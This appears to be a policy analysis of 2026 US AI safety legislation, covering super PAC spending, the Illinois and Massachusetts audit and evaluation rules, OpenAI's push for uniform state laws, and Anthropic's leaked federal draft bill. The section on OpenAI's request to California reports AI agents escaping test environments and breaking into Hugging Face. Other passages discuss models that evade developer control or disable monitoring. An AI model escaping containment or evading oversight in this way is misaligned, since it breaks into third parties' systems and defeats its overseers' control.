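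Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to support Bores. Over $13 million of this came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network run by the nonprofit Public First Action. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent, with most votes counted.

Lasher was the favourite from the start, so Bores's defeat is not clear evidence that the industry punished him for writing a safety law. Lasher had been Hochul's director of policy, and both she and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 percent when the super PAC entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote, and some observers thought the attacks had made him better known. Spending for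 Bores had no obvious effect either, since his supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one and he still lost. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

One of those companies was Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), both donations were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that many people had assumed the first donation could be used that way.

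Despite the restriction, Anthropic's donation can still increase campaign spending, because a group that receives $20 million for education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised over $80 million by the end of June. One of the network's super PACs raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

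Anthropic made its first donation two months after Hochul and the sponsors had settled the RAISE Act, so it can't have affected the deal. Most of Leading the Future's spending against Bores also came later. If this money influences laws, it will more likely do so by swaying legislators who are deciding whether to sponsor the next bill. Transformer likens the campaign to one by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which served as a warning to other politicians.

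The results since then have made the threat look weaker. By late June, AI-related super PACs on both sides had spent over $50 million across 35 elections, and Fortune (2026) concluded that the companies were getting very little in return. In November, Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans they had backed lost. Republicans did badly in general that year, so the losses are weak evidence about AI as an issue. Leading the Future had also put most of its money on candidates who were expected to win and did. Brockman had already withdrawn from a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

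## Do leading companies gain from stricter rules? The state bills of 2026

A large AI company can use a rule to keep rivals out only if the rule covers those rivals, and the frontier AI laws mostly don't. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which began as SB 315, puts its fullest duties on companies that exceed both 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The two laws therefore presumably cover mostly the same few companies. A Republican legislator in Utah used the same two numbers in a bill that failed in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

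The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued that many state AI bills add to compliance burdens "even for small developers with no ties to those states". That may be true of state AI bills in general, many of which have nothing to do with frontier models, but it is hardly true of these laws. One ambiguity could affect a start-up, however. The Illinois definition counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model might arguably count as a frontier developer. A firm below the revenue threshold would still be exempt from the law's most expensive duty, a yearly outside audit.

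The rivals most at risk are therefore companies that train very large models and have only just passed $500 million in revenue.

### What an outside check would cost

SB 53 mostly requires companies to write and publish documents, which can't cost a challenger much more than they cost OpenAI. The Illinois law and a pending Massachusetts bill are better tests of the claim that stricter rules create a barrier to entry, because they involve outside checks, which are a recurring expense. The table compares their requirements, based on Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the amendment published as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

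| | Illinois: audit | Massachusetts: audit | Massachusetts: evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | Whether the company obeys the act, and its internal controls | Whether the company obeys most of the bill's safety duties, and its internal controls | How dangerous the company's models are, and whether its own risk report is sound |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every 120 days |
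| Earliest start | January 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Standing in late 2026 | Law | Passed by the Senate only | Passed by the Senate only |

In each case, the company hires the outsider. The Massachusetts bill lets the company pay "reasonable market rates" but bars it from tying payment to the result. The bill also allows the state to arrange public or pooled funding instead.

Nobody seems to have published a price for any of these checks. Suppose each one costs $1 million (an invented figure). Illinois would require one a year, and Massachusetts at least four (an audit and three evaluations). A company with $600 million in revenue would spend about 0.2 percent of it in Illinois and 0.7 percent in Massachusetts, while a company with $40 billion would spend 0.01 percent even in Massachusetts. The smaller company would feel the cost more but could probably afford it, since it has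 already paid for a training run of a size that SB 1047 paired with a cost of over $100 million. At $10 million a check, it would spend nearly 7 percent of its revenue in Massachusetts, which might discourage it from growing. The argument that these rules create a barrier to entry therefore depends partly on a price that outsiders don't know.

Companies may have more trouble finding an evaluator than paying one. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Massachusetts amendment makes no exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. A newly covered company would have 180 days before its duties began, and might have to compete with much larger companies for the same few evaluators. To increase the supply, the amendment would have the attorney general set standards for evaluators, look into licensing them, and fund new organisations that want to do the work. Anthropic supports the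 bill, though a company that hoped to use the shortage against rivals would have little reason to support these measures.

### Illinois: the audit that both companies backed

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it has since become law. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Besides the audits, the law requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to allow 15 days. New York had already adopted 72 hours by the time Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, so accepting that deadline in Illinois was a smaller concession than it might seem.

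Anthropic also had some influence over the text. According to the radio station Rewind 93.5, later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, apparently the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. The amendments clarified who can act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. These changes fit the view that companies supply expertise, because they make the audit more workable without removing the requirement. But it isn't clear which of the four asked for which change. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and added that the bill gives private citizens no right to sue. Both changes help every company the law covers.

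An article reposted on SoylentNews suggested that the companies stood to gain commercially from the rules they supported, because big AI firms can easily meet requirements that smaller ones might struggle with. The revenue threshold removes most of this advantage, but the argument is stronger for rivals of similar size. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, told NBC News that the law mirrors testing that leading companies already do voluntarily and sets a baseline for all of them. If one company already pays for outside testing and another doesn't, a law that makes both pay helps the first.

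Google may have seen it differently. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed SB 315, but it represents many companies, so its opposition doesn't prove that Google itself objected. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told Wired that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime with no standards. That worry is reasonable because the profession is young, but the Illinois audit requires little more than the first stage of Google's own plan, in which auditors would check whether a company had followed its published framework.

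Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, reflects less well on OpenAI. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its 2024 preference for liability after a catastrophe. OpenAI was willing to accept a yearly check of its paperwork, but also wanted protection from the much larger costs that could follow a catastrophe.

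### Massachusetts: evaluations every four months

The Massachusetts provisions are part of a large economic development bill. The version that went to the Senate floor in July 2026 required safety frameworks but no outside audits. It set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether to require audits, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senator Rush offered an amendment that required both audits and evaluations, and the Senate passed the bill with both requirements on 23 July.

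Under the amendment, a large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. At least every 120 days, outside evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk. They would have access to unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, and would say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's report. They would also assess how far the models could automate AI research.

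Suppose a company tests a new model and concludes that it can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and made the required disclosures. A Massachusetts evaluator could conclude that the company was wrong about the model, and the public would read about it. But the state couldn't use that finding to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

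Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Fernandez told WIRED that the company's general position is that the transparency laws of 2025 were an important start, but that self-reporting is no longer enough for the most powerful systems. The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support the Massachusetts provisions.

OpenAI and Google oppose stricter rules in Massachusetts, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September. On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the committee negotiating the final text and to Senator Barry Finegold, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). In one letter, OpenAI warned of an "unhappy result" from fragmented oversight, according to PYMNTS's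 *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google's reasons are less clear, but separate state standards would get in the way of the national body it has proposed.

Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection, which checks the brake lights and the wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison is fair, but it also supports the Massachusetts version, because the catastrophic risks these laws address come from the models themselves, which are the engine in his comparison.

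OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear. The amendment doesn't require a company to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model, but a company might choose to wait to avoid a critical public report a few weeks after launch. Evaluators would also take up the time of the staff who prepare releases. The reviews would therefore cause some delay, but much less than an approval requirement would.

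The Massachusetts amendment supports the suspicion that Anthropic has a commercial interest. It required every large developer to publish a "risk report", five months after Anthropic had built its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy around "Risk Reports", so Anthropic would have to change less than a competitor that doesn't write such documents. The advocacy groups had good reason to copy a practice that one company was already following, so the similarity doesn't show that Anthropic supplied the wording. It also doesn't show that the requirement is a bad idea.

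Rivals of Anthropic's size could easily afford the evaluations, and Google could afford them more easily than Anthropic can. So any commercial advantage for Anthropic would come from making competitors adopt its practices. That is a weaker complaint than the one about barriers to entry, because the public may want a law that makes other companies adopt the practices of the most careful one.

The outcome is still open. Governor Maura Healey did not include the AI provisions in her original economic development proposal, and the House has not agreed to them. Six legislators from the two houses have until 5 January 2027 to reach a compromise, and NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported no sense of urgency in mid-November. Neither house held a recorded vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

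### OpenAI's plan for matching state laws

OpenAI's request that Massachusetts copy Illinois was part of a wider strategy. In May 2026, while Congress was deadlocked, Chris Lehane told Politico that OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", which he called "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) described this as persuading Democratic states to pass laws that advance Lehane's plan for a national framework. Lehane counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target. Because he is a lobbyist describing his own success, this is weak evidence that he caused either result, though Governor Hochul's decision to copy California's text was certainly what OpenAI wanted.

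OpenAI said in an August post that state laws moving "in a compatible direction" could become the foundation for a national standard, and that harmonising them didn't mean freezing them (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*). Terms.Law (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach, in which each state can go further than the one before and so raise the standard for the others. The two approaches led to the same position in Illinois but to different ones in Massachusetts, where the Senate tried to go further than any state had.

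The standard the states settle on may matter a great deal, because Congress might make it the limit on what any state can require. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws. One clause would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. But Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary published in November by Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, would let more protective state laws stand. If the clause applies as written, the Massachusetts evaluations could end soon after they begin. A company that expected such a clause would have good reason to get many states to agree on a moderate standard first, since Congress would probably draw on it when writing the federal one.

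This doesn't mean that OpenAI planned it that way. Companies save money when one set of documents satisfies every state, and filing three versions of the same incident report makes nobody safer. But Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president was spending money to get state AI laws preempted while Lehane was courting the states.

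### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August 2026, two days after its second Massachusetts letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In July its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident triggered no duty under SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). This is unsurprising, since much of the law's incident reporting depends on death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

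OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also asked for the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. No major AI developer had called for changes to SB 53 before. The requests were also a large shift for OpenAI, which a year earlier had asked California to accept other frameworks in place of the state's own rules.

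The request was narrow, though. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information", which describes the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. That definition would leave out a model that disabled the company's own monitoring or copied itself to another of the company's servers, unless it also reached somebody else's data. The wording also covers only monitoring, so a company that saw something alarming would have no new duty to tell the state.

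The timing also weakened the request, because California's legislature ends its two-year session at the end of August in even-numbered years. Lawmakers had ten days left and were unlikely to rewrite SB 53 before 2027. OpenAI may have needed the weeks after the break-in to work out what it wanted. But legislators would probably consider their own changes after such an incident, and the first company to propose wording has a better chance of setting the terms.

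On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four California bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision, two of which concern outside checks. Nair (2026) says SB 813 mandates independent risk assessments and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes SB 813 more cautiously, as creating a framework for independent assessments. The difference matters for entry barriers because a mandate imposes a cost on every company it covers, while a framework may affect only companies that opt in.

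SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary scheme. Senator Jerry McNerney's first version would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection in lawsuits over harm. This is close to Dean Ball's plan for competing private certifiers. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, also from 2025, would require auditors to meet a state standard. That partly answers one of Chamber of Progress's complaints about Illinois, that auditors are "untested".

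Newsom signed both bills later in September. OpenAI's endorsement came after the legislature had finished with the text, so the company can't have traded it for amendments. For the same reason, OpenAI gave up little by endorsing, and the endorsement isn't evidence of what the company may have asked for in the months before.

### Conviction, advantage or a ceiling

A company may support a strict rule because it believes the rule will prevent harm, because it expects the rule to burden its rivals more than itself, or because it prefers the rule to a stricter one that it thinks is coming. Large companies usually have several of these reasons at once, and their safety staff may not have the same ones as their government relations staff.

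Conviction explains Anthropic's record in 2026 fairly well. It supported evaluations that would have let outsiders publish criticism of its models, and it opposed a liability shield that would have protected it. Its support for outside checks also fits the timetable it gave in 2024 for more detailed rules. But most of what Anthropic has supported resembles what it says it already does, and it has accepted some federal preemption in its own draft bill.

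The wish to prevent stricter rules explains much of OpenAI's record. In New York and then in Massachusetts, the company wanted the state to copy an existing law instead of going further. But this explanation fits Illinois less well, because OpenAI supported that state's bill before it passed, and it became the first state law to require outside audits. OpenAI's plan for a federal law, described in a September essay on its website, also includes independent assessment. The company seems to object to frequent evaluations under one state's rules rather than to outside checks in general.

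Seeking an advantage over smaller rivals is the weakest explanation for either company's position. Companies that wanted a barrier to entry would be expected to ask for lower thresholds, but both have publicly favoured exempting smaller developers. Seeking an advantage over rivals of the same size remains a possible explanation, mainly for Anthropic.

Some future events would help distinguish these explanations. If the Massachusetts negotiators drop the evaluations, and Anthropic commissions them anyway and publishes the results, that would be good evidence of conviction, because it would bear the cost alone. If Anthropic didn't commission them, the question would stay open, because it could reply that no company should have to act alone. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that OpenAI and Google already meet and it doesn't, since that support could hardly come from a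 wish for advantage.

OpenAI's motives would be easiest to judge in states where nobody is proposing anything stricter than Illinois. CSIS lists Michigan's HB 4668 among the state bills that share the same core of published safety frameworks. If OpenAI pressed for yearly outside audits in a state like that, it couldn't be doing so to head off a harsher bill there. Its position on the FRONTIER Act would also be evidence. A company that only wants consistent rules could accept a federal minimum that lets states add their own requirements, despite some extra paperwork, but one that wants a ceiling would fight for the clause that bars states from adding any.

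Private messages would be the most direct evidence, but California's legislature refused to release such records for SB 53. Similar records may become available in Massachusetts, where voters approved a ballot question on 3 November 2026 that extends the state's public records law to the legislature and the governor's office. The Senate president has said that there are details to work out, and the attorney general is reviewing whether the measure is constitutional. If it is upheld and covers records from this session, anyone could request what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote to the negotiators while the evaluations were still in doubt.

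## When a company drafts the whole bill: Anthropic's federal proposal

Anthropic wrote the federal AI safety bill that Politico published on 16 October 2026, and confirmed the same day that it was showing the text to members of Congress. Until then it had done so quietly, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relayed Politico's report.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained the draft within days in a statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is one of the draft's harshest critics, reprinted it at length. Cimino said that Anthropic had been promoting its Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper from June, for months, and that federal policymakers understandably wanted to know what it would look like as a bill, so the company drafted one and gave it to a small number of offices already working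 on the subject.

This is believable, though none of the offices seems to have come forward. The House already had a bipartisan bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, but a staffer might still want to see the exact wording a leading developer would accept. Anthropic was also increasing its efforts in Congress generally, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that it spent more on lobbying there in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

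### The draft beside the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). They developed it from a longer discussion draft they released in June, so some critics date the bill to that month.

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act column follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Anthropic column relies on press reports and the closest published reading of the draft, Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

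| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies stopping a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion | Essentially the same |
| Sources of that danger | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some crimes by a model acting alone |
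| Who can stop it | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, whose order the company can then challenge |
| Other federal agencies | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce, which can revoke it |
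| Rules Commerce can write | Almost none | Minimum standards for safety frameworks and for evaluators, among others |
| State laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overridden; states also may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Overridden |

Much of the early press criticism applies to both bills. Mother Jones complained that the threshold for danger seemed very high and that no agency except Commerce could step in. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same threshold and a similar restriction. The numbers come from California's SB 53, which uses them to help define which risks a company has to plan for and report. The two federal texts also use them to define when the government may stop a model. A threshold that seems reasonable for planning may be too high for an emergency power, especially one that also requires the danger to be imminent.

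The bills differ more in what happens after someone finds a danger. Suppose an outside evaluator concludes that a model already in use could soon help someone release a deadly virus. Under either bill, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order, without notice if the danger were too imminent to allow notice. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

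To suspend a model under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to build its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's report, and take it to the federal district court in Washington. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how much a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. The model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled.

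The two proposals would also give evaluators different incentives. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the company had ignored the warning. Anthropic's draft lets an AI company pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but sets no standards that evaluators must meet.

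Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with a few good provisions, on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. The draft also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to protect whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. It counts protection against a catastrophe as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it is quite dangerous. It lets officials raise the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, but not lower them.

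The coverage thresholds in Anthropic's proposal are the part most relevant to the entry-barrier charge, but they have attracted little attention. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover a company training very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. If the draft keeps those thresholds, such a company with $1 billion in yearly AI revenue would need continuing outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would impose that duty only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and would require only a yearly compliance audit of the smaller company.

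On this point, Anthropic's version would be harder on its challengers than the bill already in Congress. It would also cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which New York's law mostly misses. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator, and there are good safety reasons to include it. Still, anyone who suspects Anthropic of wanting to burden rivals has better evidence in this proposal than in any of the state bills.

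### What the critics said

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Other critics went through it clause by clause over the weekend, and Mowshowitz collected their comments. He hadn't yet read the text closely, but he concluded that the bill had stronger preemption and transparency provisions than the FRONTIER Act and weaker enforcement.

Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 as a lawyer for one of its sponsors and now works for the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would leave people less protected than existing law does, mainly because it would stop state courts from ordering a company to suspend a model and make such an order very hard to get from a federal court. Nate Soares, another advocate of AI safety, made the same point.

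It isn't clear how much power the states would lose, because nobody knows how far a state court could go today. But according to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Anthropic's draft might rule out an order like that.

Calvin also objected that the proposal requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it running. The objection is a little unfair, since the judge couldn't reach that stage without looking at evidence of an imminent catastrophe. But legislators write lists of factors because judges follow them, and this list favours the developer.

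Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that Anthropic's draft failed the company's own test for overriding state law. In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Bores said the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state laws already in force. He also complained that the draft closely matched the framework and took no account of the summer's rogue AI incidents. The two complaints are in tension, but both could be right about different clauses.

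The override is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in Massachusetts, because it could have ended the outside evaluations the company was supporting there. Anthropic lobbied Congress against federal preemption in 2025, according to Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025). The company has held that a strong enough federal law could justify overriding the states, so the disagreement is mostly about whether this proposal was strong enough.

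Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic deserved credit for proposing more than other leading developers had. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and the government's power to write rules, and he expected new bills to go further because political support for AI safety had grown since July. He preferred Anthropic's provisions on continuous auditing and auditors' access to information, though he suspected the access clause had constitutional problems.

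Bullock also suggested a respectable reason for the weaker parts, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic has grounds for this distrust. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The FRONTIER Act would let a member of the president's cabinet suspend a model on his own finding.

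Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper drew a harsher conclusion from the same facts, that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than against everyone else. Distrust of the president can explain why the draft requires a judge, but it explains less well why the draft doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. Bullock later added that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A hostile administration could abuse licensing too, for example by rejecting evaluators it disliked, but Congress could limit that by giving the job to an independent body.

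Almost nothing in the draft would let the government raise its standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can evolve. The draft gives only companies the adaptability that Anthropic asked Newsom for in 2024, while the government would need a new act of Congress to respond.

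### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered four criticisms, including one about preemption. He said that Anthropic had always wanted any override of state law to be narrow, and that the draft left states free to act on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He admitted that the language was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* on 20 October that the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite the language. The new wording would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

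The first change would help with the Massachusetts problem. The second doesn't seem to answer Calvin, because requiring a company to be able to switch off its model is different from ordering it to switch the model off.

Cimino agreed that the bar for stopping a dangerous model couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace is dangerous. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Cimino also said that the power wouldn't replace export controls. If so, the draft wouldn't have prevented the June suspension, which weakens the claim that Anthropic wrote it to avoid a repeat.

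Cimino defended the damage threshold by pointing out that it came directly from California law, but said it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz objected that under such a threshold a company wouldn't have to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. He seems to be wrong about this draft, because Cimino says it requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The threshold would matter for blocking the model afterwards.

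On the summer's incidents, Cimino said Anthropic's proposal would already let courts halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. Mowshowitz welcomed this as a big improvement, but the FRONTIER Act had covered internal use since July. Cimino promised further proposals on incident reporting, requirements for evaluators, stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, and how the government might slow the whole industry.

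On the day of the leak, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But days later, Cimino described it as text for discussion that didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

### What has happened since

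Nobody seems to have introduced Anthropic's draft in Congress, and the company doesn't seem to have published a revised text. On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both houses, to take effect in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, require more incident reports, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones.

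Trahan's additions overlap with Anthropic's draft, which also dealt with automated AI research. But they overlap as much with what Anthropic's critics wanted, and on state law she has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic. So there is no good evidence yet that anyone has reused the company's wording.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These include assessing the risks of models that a company trains or uses internally, and giving evaluators the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

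InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. These positions reverse the October draft on licensing and preemption, six weeks after critics attacked it on both. The criticism probably contributed to the change, but the election may have too, and Cimino had already said that new proposals were coming.

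Some of the new proposals go beyond what Anthropic does itself. The company plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, so the law would slow Anthropic down, but it would slow its competitors too. The communication scholar Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Making every company wait benefits the one in front, even if the rule is also a good one.

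The November proposal is an outline without the details that caused the trouble in October. In it, Anthropic repeats its June position that the government should be able to block a model, but doesn't specify who would have to prove what, or to whom. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, responded that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

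Common Dreams judged Amodei's outline more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, and none of those companies seems to have published a complete bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that OpenAI's June blueprint reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence whose prerequisites are unstated. It would be harder to leave them out of a bill, which has to specify who acts first and with what authority.

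### Whether a named author is better

Nobody has established who asked for most of the late changes to SB 53, but critics identified the weak clauses in Anthropic's draft within a weekend, and by the following Tuesday the company had promised to rewrite one of them. Anyone can also compare later bills with the draft. If a future act tells a judge to decide "without deference" and to weigh the harm to the developer, Anthropic's draft will be a likely source.

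On the other hand, a complete draft can shape a law far more than a single edit. It specifies which agency acts and what counts as an emergency, and everyone else starts by arguing about those choices. Early wording can also carry over into later bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal discussion draft of June closely tracked the state laws, including their definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's proposal also borrowed from California's law.

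A draft also shapes a debate through what it omits, because omissions are harder to notice than bad clauses. Critics quickly saw that Anthropic's draft didn't require evaluators to be licensed and let Commerce write hardly any rules, because the FRONTIER Act provided for both licensing and rulemaking. If Anthropic's draft had come first, critics would have had to think of these provisions themselves. The draft might then have become the starting point for bargaining, as Mowshowitz feared, instead of looking weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

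But Anthropic's authorship became public only because Politico reported it. Until then, a few congressional offices had the text, and the company's critics couldn't respond to it. Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft publicly on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and they invited comments from industry, academia, civil society and the public, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic could have published its bill on the day it first sent it to Congress, so that critics could respond before any staffer copied from it.

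After October, companies may decide to state only principles in public and give lawmakers their detailed wording by phone. Anthropic wrote down exactly what it wanted and took several days of public abuse for it, while whoever asked California to require reports of stolen model weights only after an injury has received none. Congressional offices could discourage such private requests by publishing the drafts and line edits they receive from outside, with the senders' names.

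## Can lawmakers get the knowledge elsewhere?

A legislator who knows that a company asked for a clause still has to decide whether the clause is a good idea. For most disputed clauses, people outside the AI companies probably know enough to judge. If they didn't, lawmakers would have to trust the companies or guess. The view that companies mainly supply expertise depends on outsiders lacking the knowledge to judge the disputed clauses.

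### What only a developer knows

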